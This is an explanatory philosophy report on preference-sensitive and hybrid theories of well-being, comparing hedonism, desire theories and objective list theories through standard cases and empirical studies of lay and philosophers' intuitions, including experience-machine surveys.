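# Theories of well-being in which preferences matter but are not everything

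## What a theory of well-being says, and where preferences come in

In philosophy, a person's well-being (or welfare) is how well her life goes for her, as opposed to how admirable it is or how useful to other people. A theory of well-being is an account of what that consists in. Some philosophers since antiquity have answered that it consists in pleasure. In the twentieth century many philosophers and economists came to favour getting what you want. A preference-sensitive theory takes over a good deal of that later answer without taking all of it. On such a theory satisfied preferences are central to a good life, but some of the things people want may do nothing for them, and some things may be good for them whether they want them or not. (Philosophers tend to write "desire" where economists write "preference"; for now little turns on the difference.)

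The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* opens with the usual definition, that well-being is what is non-instrumentally good for a person. This excludes things that are good only as a means to something else, and things that are good but not good for that person.

"Non-instrumentally" rules out things that are good only as means, such as money. As the philosopher Chris Heathwood points out in *Subjective theories of well-being* (2014), if winning the lottery improves your life, it does so through its effects on other parts of your life, such as whether you can pay for college, and those may in turn matter only for what they lead to. A theory of well-being is about the things at the end of that chain. It doesn't address whether having children or spending less time online tends to make people better off, which is a reasonable question but one about causes.

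The phrase "good for a person" distinguishes well-being from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer is a good feature of the painting, but it is not good for the painting. If you give money to charity, your act may be morally good and the money may be good for those who receive it, but whether giving it was good for you is a separate question. Even if we could prove that being virtuous always benefits the virtuous person, being moral and being well off would still be different things. Being good for someone is also different from making the world better. Heathwood gives the example of wicked people who prosper. You might think it bad that their lives go well, but you can think this only if you accept that their lives do go well.

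Not everyone accepts that being "good for" someone is a distinct kind of value. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that if I call pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that I have it. Thomas Hurka revived the argument in 2021, and Eden Lin answered it in 2025. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that Moore assumes what he sets out to show, that plain "good" is enough for every judgement of value we want to make. That seems a fair reply, and every theory below relies on the notion Moore rejected.

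### The three usual families

Most discussions still follow Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) in sorting theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classical utilitarian, measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is, which suggests that pleasure is a single kind of sensation that varies in amount. But slaking a thirst, solving a puzzle and knowing that your child is happy do not feel alike. Parfit proposed that what pleasures share is that the person having them wants to be having them. On the resulting view, preference-hedonism, the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric.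 A preference-hedonist says that the torment was better for him. Preferences therefore matter even in a form of hedonism, which is supposed to be about feeling. The standard complaint against hedonism is that people care about more than their own experiences.

Desire theorists hold that what is good in itself for a person is getting what she wants, and what is bad in itself for her is not getting it. Most add that the stronger the desire, the more its satisfaction is worth. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, distinguishes two ways to score a whole life on this view. One can add up all its satisfactions and frustrations, or ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. The answers can differ, since somebody may prefer a life with fewer satisfied desires. Part of the theory's popularity comes from economics. Around 1920 A. C. Pigou still thought that welfare consisted of states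 of mind, but he needed something he could measure in money, and money can measure states of mind only indirectly, through what people want. Later welfare economists stopped referring to states of mind and defined welfare in terms of wants. The standard objection to the desire theory is that people can want worthless things.

The word "satisfaction" can mislead, because a desire counts as satisfied whenever what the person wants is the case, even if they don't feel satisfied or never find out. In Parfit's best-known case, you meet a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, you strongly want him to recover, and you never see him again. If he recovers, your desire is satisfied even though you don't know it. (Whether his recovery makes *your* life go better is a separate question, and it bears on which desires count.) Likewise, if you want not to be deceived, and your friends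 deceive you so well that you never suspect it, your desire is frustrated even though you feel fine.

One could instead define satisfaction so that a desire counts as satisfied when the person *believes* she has what she wants. Christopher Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, calls this subjective satisfaction and observes that it turns a theory about the state of the world into a theory about states of mind. This report keeps the standard sense.

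Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people, whether or not people want the good things or want to avoid the bad ones. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being betrayed and losing one's liberty or dignity. The list can also include pleasure. The standard objection is that a person may have a listed good and be indifferent to it.

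This family often differs from desire theories more in the order of explanation than in the things on the list. In the deception example, a desire theorist says that deception is bad for you because you do not want it, while an objective list theorist says that you do not want it because it is bad for you. Heathwood lists fifteen plausible goods, from health and friendship to aesthetic appreciation, and remarks that most people enjoy and want all of them, so accepting every item would not tell you which family you belong to.

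### Constituents and explanatory factors

This overlap is one reason why Woodard thinks the threefold classification should be abandoned. He argues that it is too narrow, because L. W. Sumner's view that welfare is authentic happiness doesn't fit comfortably into any of the three families, and neither does the coherent view that nothing is good for anyone. He also argues that it is confusing, because it conflates two questions that Roger Crisp had separated: which things make up a person's welfare, and what makes those things part of her welfare.

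Hedonism seems to answer the question of which things are good for us, while most desire theories are better read as explaining why things are good for us. "Objective list" theories partly do both. These questions are independent, so people who agree on what is good for us can still hold different theories of why. Suppose several people agree that pleasure is the only thing good for us. One says it is good because of how pleasant it is, another because we want it, and another because it is objectively valuable. Woodard adds someone who thinks it is good because Dionysus made it so.

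Woodard replaces the old scheme with two classifications. The first concerns why things are good for a person. The explanation may appeal only to the person's attitudes, at least partly to objective value, or to something else, such as biological function, or there may be no general explanation. The second concerns which things are good for a person. It asks whether a theory admits only experiences and whether it admits only satisfied desires, which gives four classes. Together the two classifications yield sixteen combinations, not all of them attractive. The three old family names are still useful shorthand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps them while granting that they can hide other ways of dividing the field. But they are not enough on their own to state a preference-sensitive theory clearly.

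In the chapter *Hybrid Theories*, Woodard calls a thing that is itself part of someone's well-being a *constituent* of it, and a feature that helps to explain why it is a constituent an explanatory *factor*. Satisfied desire can be either. If you say that knowledge is good for Ann because she wants it, her wanting it is a factor. If you say that getting her way is one of the things good for Ann because running her own life is objectively valuable, satisfied desire is a constituent and the factor is an objective value. Preferences matter in both theories, but the theories are quite different.

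Pluralism is the claim that well-being has more than one kind of constituent, while a hybrid theory claims that more than one factor explains why something is a constituent. Someone who thinks pleasure and knowledge are both good for us, each because it is objectively valuable, is a pluralist but not a hybrid theorist. If we instead say that only enjoyed achievement is good for us, and that it is good because it is both enjoyed and worthwhile, we have a hybrid theory with one constituent. A theory can also be both pluralist and hybrid. Woodard notes that even the slogan "well-being is enjoying the good" is ambiguous, since enjoyment and goodness might be two constituents, or two parts of a single one, or enjoyment might be the only constituent and goodness the condition under which it counts.

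Philosophers use the word "hybrid" more and less strictly. In the narrow use, a hybrid theory is one on which something benefits you only if you have a favouring attitude toward it (you want, like, enjoy or value it) *and* it is objectively good. This requirement is called joint necessity. Woodard thinks it is only a special case. On his view, a theory is hybrid if how much one factor contributes depends on how much of the other is present, and each factor may still contribute something alone. The broad use also includes theories on which some things are good for you because you want them, others are good for you regardless, and the two never interact. In 2012 Woodard included "disjunctive hybrid" views, on which being wanted, being a certain kind of experience or perhaps being objectively valuable is each enough to make something good for you, but in the later chapter he sets aside a similar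 view as a different sense of the word.

This report uses "hybrid theory" in the broad sense, for any theory on which attitudes and objective value both help determine what benefits a person. A definition should not settle whether something must be both wanted and objectively valuable to benefit a person, or whether either is enough, because that is among the most contested questions in the area. Attitudes and objective value can even combine within a single good. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *Hybrid Goods*, argue that the value of a friendship depends partly on what the friends happen to favour and partly on what friendship objectively is.

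### Two ways for preferences to fall short of everything

One way for a theory to make preferences matter without making them everything is to discount some of them. Few desire theorists count every desire a person has. Many leave out desires for things wanted only as a means to something else. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only for her ski trip, and then has to cancel the trip. When the snow falls, it does her no good. Other theorists leave out desires that rest on ignorance, or desires that have nothing to do with the person's own life, such as a preference about how many moons Uranus has.

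A theory with filters like these is still a desire theory, because it says that a person benefits only from getting what she wants, even though it excludes some of her desires. A theory becomes a hybrid when it filters desires by the *worth* of their objects, so that satisfying a desire for something worthless does not benefit her. Objective value then partly explains what benefits her, even though every constituent of well-being is still a satisfied desire. The two kinds of theory can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a theorist who says "only informed desires count" may be relying on the assumption that informed people would not want worthless things.

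The other way is to count more things as good for a person. A theorist can give every preference its full weight and still deny that preferences are everything, because she thinks that knowledge or friendship, say, does people some good even if they have no interest in it. Unlike filtering preferences by worth, this violates Woodard's "desire requirement", the requirement that someone's welfare consist only of satisfactions of her desires, or of desires suitably related to hers. A theory can both filter preferences and add other goods, and several of the more plausible ones do.

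### An example: Ruth's year

Ruth is a schoolteacher with a year of paid leave, and she can spend it in one of two ways.

She could rent a room by the sea and collect sea glass, sorting it by shade and keeping the greens. She wants this very much, and for its own sake. Nothing about green glass gives anyone a reason to want it; she just likes how it looks. Or she could join two old friends who are working through two centuries of handwritten tide records, and help them write the first full history of how their harbour changed. That year would bring her knowledge, a real achievement and a closer friendship. She also wants this for its own sake, but only mildly.

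| | How much Ruth wants it | What is objectively good in it |
|---|---|---|
| The shore year | Very much | Next to nothing |
| The archive year | A little | Knowledge, achievement, friendship |

To set other considerations aside, we can stipulate that the two years cost the same, that her friends would manage well enough without her, that nobody else gains or loses by her choice, and that neither year is more virtuous. She knows what each year would be like, and this has not changed what she wants. She would enjoy both, but she would enjoy the shore year a good deal more.

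A desire theorist and a hedonist will both say that the shore year is better for Ruth. An objective list theorist will choose the archive if her list contains only the goods in the right-hand column. If it also includes enjoyment, she will have to weigh that against the other goods. A preference-sensitive theorist's choice depends on how she combines wanting and worth. If she thinks that something benefits Ruth only when Ruth wants it and it has worth, she will find almost no benefit in the shore year. If she thinks that either is enough, she will find some benefit in both years and will need a way to compare them.

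Woodard makes the same point about a case of Heathwood's, in which you want to reward a friend with a concert. She would be ecstatic to hear Madonna and would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis, but suppose Davis's music is much more worth enjoying. Some hybrid theories favour Davis, while others, which put the amount of enjoyment first, favour Madonna, so knowing that a theory is a hybrid does not settle which concert would be better for her.

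Anyone building a preference-sensitive theory must therefore decide whether one of the pure theories is good enough, which preferences count, and whether something must be both wanted and worthwhile to benefit a person, or only one of these. She must check that preferences affect well-being in ways that the objective goods in her theory do not already account for, and choose a rule for combining preferences with those goods. Then she must say how the theory applies to people whose preferences change, narrow to fit their circumstances or are missing, and how to compare one person's well-being with another's.

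## Deciding whether preferences alone, or objective goods alone, are enough

A preference-sensitive theory is more complicated than a pure desire theory or a pure objective list theory, so there is no reason to build one if either simpler theory works. Philosophers who think neither works usually rely on a few imagined cases, in which people get exactly what they want but seem no better off, or have everything on the objective list but don't care about it.

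### People who want pointless things

Richard Kraut imagined a man who devotes every winter to knocking down icicles. He wants to get to as many as possible before the thaw, and he has hired workers and trucks to help with those on tall buildings. Woodard, who discusses the case, adds that the man gets no pleasure from it. Kraut thinks satisfying this desire does not contribute to the man's well-being at all. On a desire theory, it contributes a good deal, because the desire is strong.

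John Rawls imagines a gifted person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Suppose he does this all day, every day, and wants nothing else. Critics of the desire theory think he would be better off if he wanted to do something worthwhile and did that instead.

Neither man is obviously making a mistake. The icicle fanatic knows what icicles are and that they will melt anyway. So a desire theorist can't easily avoid the problem by counting only the desires people would have if they were well informed.

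In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) sets out the argument such cases are supposed to support. He calls a desire defective if satisfying it does not make the person better off.

1. There are defective desires.
2. If the desire theory is true, there are no defective desires.
3. So the desire theory is not true.

Heathwood replies that the argument confuses two ways satisfying a desire can be bad for you. It is bad for you *all things considered* if you would lead a worse life after satisfying the desire than you would otherwise. It is bad for you *intrinsically* if, of two lives that differ only in whether the desire is satisfied, the one in which it is satisfied is worse.

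Suppose you are thirsty and want to drink from a river that, unknown to you, is polluted. Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that quenching your thirst satisfies a desire of strength 5 and the sickness afterwards frustrates desires with a combined strength of 20. A desire theorist adds these up, gets minus 15, and agrees that drinking is bad for you all things considered, so premise 2 is false on that reading. To check the other reading, we can look only at the time before the sickness begins. During that time you are better off than if you were still thirsty, so there was nothing wrong with the satisfaction itself, and on this reading the example does not support premise 1.

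The same reply works for someone who wants to ride a motorcycle at high speed while drunk, and for someone who can't face the dentist. It even covers some shallow tastes. If you only ever want Muzak, you may get bored with it and have nothing else to turn to, or you may never want it as intensely as you could have come to want Mozart. Either way you end up with less satisfaction. The desire theorist therefore has a good answer to most everyday examples of people wanting what is bad for them.

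This reply doesn't work for the icicle fanatic or the grass counter, because we can stipulate that their projects frustrate nothing else they want. In these cases Heathwood rejects the critics' verdict. He agrees that the grass counter's life lacks excellence, but he thinks a life that rates poorly for excellence, virtue, dignity and achievement may still go well for the person living it. He takes the same line on a much nastier case of Fred Feldman's, in which a terrorist wants nothing more than to see children suffer, and gets his way. Heathwood thinks the terrorist is well off, and that the injustice of this is part of what outrages us.

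That seems right about the terrorist. But the terrorist delights in what he does, and the icicle fanatic, as Woodard describes him, doesn't. Perhaps we are willing to call the terrorist well off because of his delight, in which case the example doesn't help the desire theorist with joyless satisfactions. Heathwood also points out that we could harm the grass counter by forbidding him to count. But forbidding him would presumably upset him too, so this doesn't show that the counting itself was good for him.

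The critics also have trouble saying what makes an activity pointless. Heathwood considers several answers. Counting grass is not morally bad, and although it is morally neutral, so are playing the piano, collecting stamps and climbing rocks. If the point of those is that they are fun, counting grass can be fun too. In *The Desirability of the Good*, a defence of the objective list theory, Reichlin (2025) counts stamp collecting as an achievement but not grass counting, because a goal needs "a recognizable place in human life". It is hard to tell whether the two activities differ in worth or only in how many people do them. Ruth, who wants to spend her year sorting sea glass by shade, would be doing something very like stamp collecting, but less common.

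Denying the critics' verdict also has a drawback. Heathwood concedes that it may force desire theorists to deny that the fact that an act would benefit someone is always a reason to do it. If every icicle benefits the fanatic, and every benefit is a reason for anyone who could provide it, then a passer-by who could help has some reason to do so. In the 2005 paper, Heathwood accepts that the grass counter himself has a reason to count. But he thinks whether anyone else has a reason to help depends on whether the outcome would be good, and not merely good for the counter. This position is consistent, but it weakens the link between well-being and ordinary kindness, because we usually think that if something would be good for a friend, that is already some reason to help her get it.

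Two of Parfit's cases give the desire theorist more trouble. In one, you want a sick stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but you never hear of it. No frustrated desire offsets this satisfaction, and few people will say that your life went better because of it. Heathwood himself said in 2005 that such cases probably made the simple desire theory false. In the other, Parfit offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he promises you ample supplies for life. If we just add up satisfactions, you should accept, but Parfit thinks few people would.

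These two cases don't show that objective value matters, though. A theorist could exclude the first desire because it has too little to do with your own life, and the second because you would rather not have it. Only the pointless desires give her a reason to appeal to objective value. The icicle fanatic is the most persuasive of these cases, but he also gets no enjoyment, so his case may show only that a satisfied desire has to be enjoyed to benefit you. A grass counter who loves counting would be a better test of whether objective value matters, and it is much less obvious that he gains nothing.

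### Goods that leave a person cold

A woman might be healthy, know a great deal, have done impressive things and have people who love her, yet take no pleasure in any of it and have no wish for it to continue. A theorist who holds that these things are good for people whatever their attitudes has to say that she is very well off.

Peter Railton wrote that what is good for a person must be connected with what she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if she were rational and aware. This is the source of the alienation objection, which is that, on an objective theory, things can be good for someone even if they mean nothing to her. Philosophers often call the missing connection "resonance". Heathwood suspects that most people who accept Railton's principle do so because it simply seems right, as it did to Railton, though some philosophers have offered further arguments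 for it.

Woodard reports Shelly Kagan's view that such a woman's life is rich in good things and may be going fairly well, even though *she* is not particularly well off. Heathwood drew a similar distinction in the opposite direction when he said that the grass counter's life is poor in excellence but not in well-being. Both sides can therefore explain away an awkward case by saying that our judgement of it concerns something other than well-being. Someone who believes that the woman's knowledge benefits her can reply that this belief is about well-being alone.

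For the objection to work, the person who has all these goods must feel little either way, rather than be miserable as people often picture her. Most objective lists count misery as bad, so an objective theorist can already explain why a miserable person is badly off. She must also have thought about the goods she has and still find nothing in them that appeals to her. Reichlin points out that people rarely notice or enjoy their health and then miss it badly when they lose it, but Railton can agree that health is good for them, since they would be glad of it if they thought about it.

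Guy Fletcher replies that many of the usual goods already require positive attitudes. You can't be someone's friend without caring about her and liking her company, and you can't be happy without some positive attitude. The woman described above could not have real friends, because she would not care about them. If a list contains only goods like these, nobody who is indifferent to everything in her life can be well off by its standards. So not every objective theory allows a completely indifferent person to be very well off.

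Fletcher recognises that this won't satisfy everyone. One difficulty is that caring about your friend is not the same as caring about friendship. Reichlin argues, against defenders of his own kind of theory, that you may find yourself in a friendship you never wanted, and that wanting your friend to be happy doesn't show that the friendship fulfils any deep desire of yours. Similarly, somebody might be happy without valuing happiness.

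The larger difficulty is that some goods on the usual lists contain no such attitude. John Finnis's list includes knowledge, and you can know something without liking or wanting the knowledge. Suppose Ruth's year in the archive leaves her knowing the date of every dredging of the harbour since 1820, and she doesn't care about any of it. This still counts as knowledge, but Fletcher's reply gives us no reason to think it does her any good, and the alienation objection applies to it in full.

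Reichlin tries a different reply. He thinks something belongs on the list only if it is *desirable*, which he spells out in five conditions:

- most people want it most of the time;
- most people who get it welcome it, even if they did not want it before;
- the satisfaction it gives lasts;
- people who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it;
- people miss it deeply when they lose it.

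He argues that knowledge passes this test. People want at least some of it, complete ignorance would rule out most serious projects, and those who notice their minds failing in old age are usually more troubled by this than by losing physical strength. So if you are indifferent to knowledge now, you would probably come to value it after experiencing some.

This makes alienation rarer, but it doesn't remove the problem. Reichlin accepts that some reasonable people may never come to value one of the goods, and he holds that it would be good for them anyway. The objection was about those people, so what most others come to feel does not answer it. His evidence is also compatible with a desire theory. If somebody comes to love learning at fifty, a desire theorist can say that learning began to benefit her then, while Reichlin would say that it had been benefiting her all along without her realising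 it.

Woodard notes that desire theories are not completely safe from alienation either. If what is good for you is the object you want, you are sure to have a positive attitude toward it. But some desire theorists, including Heathwood (2005), say that what is good for you is the combination of the object and your wanting it. You may well want the object but have no attitude toward the combination.

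### From two failures to a middle position

The reasoning that has led many philosophers to a mixed theory goes roughly like this:

1. Some satisfied desires do nothing for a person, because what she wanted is worthless.
2. Some objective goods do nothing for a person, because she doesn't care about them.
3. So neither a pure desire theory nor a pure objective theory is true.
4. So attitudes and objective value both help to determine what benefits a person.

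The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third, because two theories can fail without a mixture of them being true. It also matters why you accept step 1. If your reason is the joyless icicle fanatic, a hedonist can agree that he gains nothing, and that the woman who is left cold gains nothing, because neither of them feels any pleasure. Woodard describes another possibility, that well-being consists in getting what you want *and* enjoying it. That view gives the same two verdicts using two kinds of attitude and no objective value. To reach a theory in which worth matters, you need the stronger claim that worth makes a difference even when the person both wants and enjoys what she gets, or even when she does neither.

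A mixed theory may also have the faults of both theories it combines. If being wanted is enough to make something good for a person, and being worthwhile is also enough, then every icicle does the fanatic some good and Ruth's unloved dates do her some good. The argument was meant to avoid both conclusions. If something must be both wanted and worthwhile, those conclusions no longer follow, but a harmless pleasure in something worthless adds nothing to anyone's life. A theory that also gives a lot of weight to worth may imply that Heathwood's Madonna fan would do better to hear Miles Davis, and she could fairly complain of alienation. Doubts about whether objective value exists, and how we could know about it, apply to any theory that uses it, mixed or pure.

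So, as Woodard recommends, one has to take a particular mixture and see what it implies about particular cases.

### How to test a case

The definition of intrinsic badness suggests a test. We can compare two lives that differ only in the respect in question and see whether one seems better for the person. In practice, it is difficult to keep everything else fixed.

To test whether knowledge is good for Ruth in itself, we might imagine two archive years with the same friends and the same enjoyment. In one, the tide records are genuine. In the other, they are forgeries that give her false beliefs about the harbour, and she never finds out. If the first year seems better for her, that may be because she wanted to learn the truth, which a desire theorist can also say. So we also have to suppose that she doesn't care whether the records are genuine. But then it is a little hard to understand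 why she would spend a year in an archive, which makes our judgement about her less reliable.

It also matters which two lives we compare. When critics say that the grass counter would be better off doing something worthwhile, they are comparing him with someone who has different desires. He might be worse off than a contented mathematician but still better off than if he wanted to count and couldn't. The first comparison supports the claim that worth adds something to well-being, but only the second bears on whether satisfying a worthless desire is good for him at all. Heathwood notices that the most compelling examples of pointlessness involve entire lives: spending a lifetime throwing a ball against a wall is pathetic, though spending an afternoon that way is charming. When we imagine the lifetime, it is hard not to think of everything else the person might have done.

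Once the two lives are fixed, it helps to ask what an adviser who cared only about this person would want for her. Such an adviser would ignore whether the life would make a good biography or be useful to others. Heathwood gives the example of twins in a dentist's waiting room. For an hour, one listens to Muzak and the other to a Mozart concerto on headphones. They want their music equally strongly and enjoy it equally. If you cared only about the first twin, would you want to swap his music for the other's? Heathwood sees no reason to think the first twin is worse off, and for a single hour it is hard to disagree.

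People who love us differ somewhat from advisers of this kind. As Heathwood says, we want those we love to be well off, but also to be good people and to achieve worthwhile things. A mother's dismay that her son counts grass may be about his lack of excellence. It can help to ask whether she would be sorry *for* him or only disappointed *in* him.

Imagining an adviser doesn't help define well-being. Heathwood objects to Richard Arneson's suggestion that the adviser's sole aim should be the person's well-being, because the theory would then define what is good for you as what someone who wants what is good for you would want you to have. Imagining an adviser is a harmless way to concentrate on the right question, but it can't settle a disagreement between theorists. If you already think that knowledge benefits people who don't care about it, you will imagine an adviser who wants Ruth to have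 it.

### How widely people share these judgements

So a lot depends on verdicts about cases. Philosophers tend to report their own verdicts as if everyone shared them, and some researchers have checked whether people do.

In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) asked lay people about combinations of inner states and outer circumstances. In one story, a man feels cheerful and satisfied but doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants judged whether he was happy, was doing well, had a good life and so on, both before and after they learned of the deception. For every term, his state of mind mattered far more than the facts he didn't know about, although those facts affected "good life" and "doing well" more than "happy". When the researchers directly varied whether circumstances were good or bad, circumstances had a sizeable effect, but still a smaller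 one than states of mind.

Those studies did not test getting what you want. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues (2024), in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, did. They recruited 1,253 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each of them one short life story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. Across the stories they varied his happiness, how far his career was what he had wanted, or his achievement, and tried to keep the other two constant. Then they asked "How well did Richard's life go for him?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answers were:

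| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |

Happiness made the largest difference of the three. It changed the average rating by 2.8 points between the low and high versions, compared with 1.3 for achievement and about 1 for Richard getting what he wanted. Participants thought he was no worse off if he had wanted a different career than if he had no particular wish.

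The average rating for the neutral happiness condition, 5.77 out of 7 across the three careers, bears on the alienation objection. In the painter's version of the story, Richard is a celebrated artist who goes through life without feeling strongly about his success either way, which makes him similar to Kagan's owner of unenjoyed goods. These respondents did not think that goods stop counting when their owner takes no pleasure in them. But Richard had always wanted to be a painter, so a desire theorist could also claim this result as support.

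In a second study, with 1,128 participants, Bronsteen and colleagues compared happiness with getting what one wants and with success. In one version of the story, Jenny enjoys teaching ballet in a small town, although she always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris and still does. In another, she is the famous ballerina and has the life she would choose, but feels bad most of the time. The researchers wrote similar stories about a doctor and a business owner, and others that contrasted happiness with success. Characters who were happy without getting what they wanted averaged 5.57, compared with 3.71 for those who got what they wanted but were unhappy. In the stories about success, happy but unsuccessful characters averaged 5.02, compared with 3.89 for successful but unhappy ones.

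The researchers warn that they can't be sure the happy Jenny is as happy as the successful Jenny is successful. They put more trust in a statistical analysis of how participants rated the characters' happiness, satisfaction and success, in which happiness also had the greatest weight. The second study is also hard to use against desire theories. The unhappy ballerina has one large desire satisfied, but she presumably also wants not to feel sad, angry and irritable every day, and those desires are frustrated. If we add up her satisfied and frustrated desires as Heathwood does, she might be badly off on a desire theory too. And "achievement" in the first study mostly meant fame and professional recognition, so we can learn little from it about knowledge or friendship.

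The weight lay people give to happiness might suggest that hedonism is true, and that a theory of well-being needs neither desires nor objective goods. For decades most philosophers thought Robert Nozick's experience machine had ruled this out. Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. Once inside, they would not remember plugging in. In his 1974 version people plug in for two years at a time, and in the 1989 version for life. If only experiences mattered to well-being, it seems people should plug in. Most say they would refuse, and Nozick's followers concluded that contact with reality is good for us in itself.

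The experience machine is a much weaker objection to desire theories than to hedonism, since most people want to live in the real world and the machine would frustrate that desire. But some people would happily plug in, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that a desire theorist has to say the machine would be better for them. If you think they too would lose something, you are relying on an objective good.

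Most people refuse to plug in. When Dan Weijers put Nozick's original case to 79 students, only 16 per cent would plug in, and in *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), 29 per cent would. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study ignored some part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which have nothing to do with their own well-being.

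De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, proposed that people are mostly just reluctant to give up the life they have. He asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Only 13 per cent chose reality in one version, but that figure needs some caution because the real life on offer was in a maximum-security prison and the groups were small. Weijers tried to reduce the same bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine and has had most of his enjoyable experiences there. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 54.5 per cent of 82 respondents said Boris should choose the machine. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, discusses evidence that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter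 it permanently. This is a difficulty for the adviser test, because the answer seems to depend on whether you are advising yourself or somebody else.

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. But the pill changes how you feel without replacing the world you perceive, so accepting it does not mean giving up reality in the same way. A better test would compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in the machine. Rowland asked about two equally pleasant lives of a stranger, and more than 90 per cent of respondents said that the stranger should choose the real one. However, they could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say.

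Results like these can undermine a philosopher's claim that a verdict is obvious to everyone, and they can show that people are answering a different question from the one the philosopher meant to ask. But they can't establish what is good for people. Even if everybody preferred reality, it would not follow that reality is good for them in itself. At most, its being good for them might be the best explanation of the preference, and the work on bias suggests a competing explanation. Bronsteen and colleagues think lay opinion should count for more with those who accept Railton's principle, because on that principle what is good for people must be something they do or can care about. An objective list theorist can dismiss lay opinion more easily.

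Professional philosophers answer differently from lay people. Bronsteen and colleagues cite the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers which views they accepted or leaned toward. On well-being, 53 per cent chose the objective list, 19 per cent desire satisfaction and 13 per cent hedonism, and 77 per cent of those asked about the experience machine would not enter. There are reasons to be cautious about deferring to them. Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than lay people across different versions of the machine and ignored its stipulations about as often, and philosophers have also read the textbooks in which the machine refutes hedonism. The survey figures also don't show how many philosophers reject mixed theories. Respondents could choose more than one view, about a fifth gave some other answer, and thirteen wrote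 in "hybrid". A philosopher who thinks that getting what you want is one good among several could reasonably have chosen "objective list".

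## Choosing which preferences count

Anyone who gives preferences a central place in well-being has to say which preferences they mean, which depends partly on what a preference is. People use the word "want" for at least two different attitudes, and both differ from enjoying something or valuing it.

### Wanting, enjoying and valuing

In 1969 the philosopher Justin Gosling described a man who longs to go for a walk after a morning's work. A note arrives from a depressed friend who relies on him, and he reluctantly goes to see the friend instead. He will say that he didn't want to see his friend at all. But he was free to go for his walk, so in another sense he most wanted to see his friend.

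In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) says that both answers are true because they are about different attitudes. A *behavioural* desire is a disposition to act so as to bring something about, and its strength depends on what the person would choose. The other kind of desire is genuine attraction: you find something appealing, are at least a little enthusiastic about it, and tend to view it with pleasure. Every day, people voluntarily do things that don't attract them, although they must have a behavioural desire to do them.

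Economists have mostly used the behavioural sense, partly because choices are easier to observe than feelings. Heathwood thinks only attraction matters to well-being, and his main argument is that this restriction solves several problems that otherwise seem unrelated. In one of his cases, a smoker quits and spends a month craving cigarettes almost constantly, but each time chooses not to have one. In the behavioural sense he always does what he most wants, yet he would say the month was terrible. Counting attraction instead explains why, because he is attracted to smoking and not to abstaining.

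In another case, from Fred Feldman, a woman called Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton when she hears other visitors say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees. She would pay more to avoid this than to get almost anything else she wants that day, so measured by her choices, she has just acquired a very strong desire, and she gets what she wants. But she is no better off than if she had overheard nothing. She has no real feeling about being eaten because she knows there is no danger, so on Heathwood's view, satisfying this desire doesn't add to her well-being.

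The restriction also helps a desire theorist respond to Parfit's offer of a harmless daily drug that you will always crave and always have. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a bare urge to turn on any radio he sees. If the addict takes his drug from a bare urge like this, it does him no good (and the icicle fanatic may be no different). If the drug appeals to him every morning, Heathwood thinks the addiction benefits him, much as a new hobby would, since Parfit stipulates that it brings none of the illness, expense and worry that make addictions bad. Some people will dislike this answer, but it is hard to say what the addict is missing.

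A critic might object that this leaves out beings who pursue goals without any feeling. Heathwood holds that if such a being plays chess to win but doesn't mind losing, winning doesn't benefit it, just as winning didn't benefit Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He suspects that people who disagree are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does find things appealing and even cries.

Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, proposes a more definite criterion than "appeal" or "enthusiasm". Your attitude makes a thing good for you if and only if you are disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for you if and only if you are disposed to take displeasure in it. To take pleasure in something is to have a pleasant experience that represents it, so it isn't enough that the thing causes you pleasure. The thing you take pleasure in is itself good for you, as well as the pleasure, which is why the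 view is not a form of hedonism. If you take pleasure in your friends' affection, a perfect illusion of affection would give you the same pleasure, but you would lack the further good of the affection itself. A hedonic subjectivist can therefore agree with people who refuse the experience machine.

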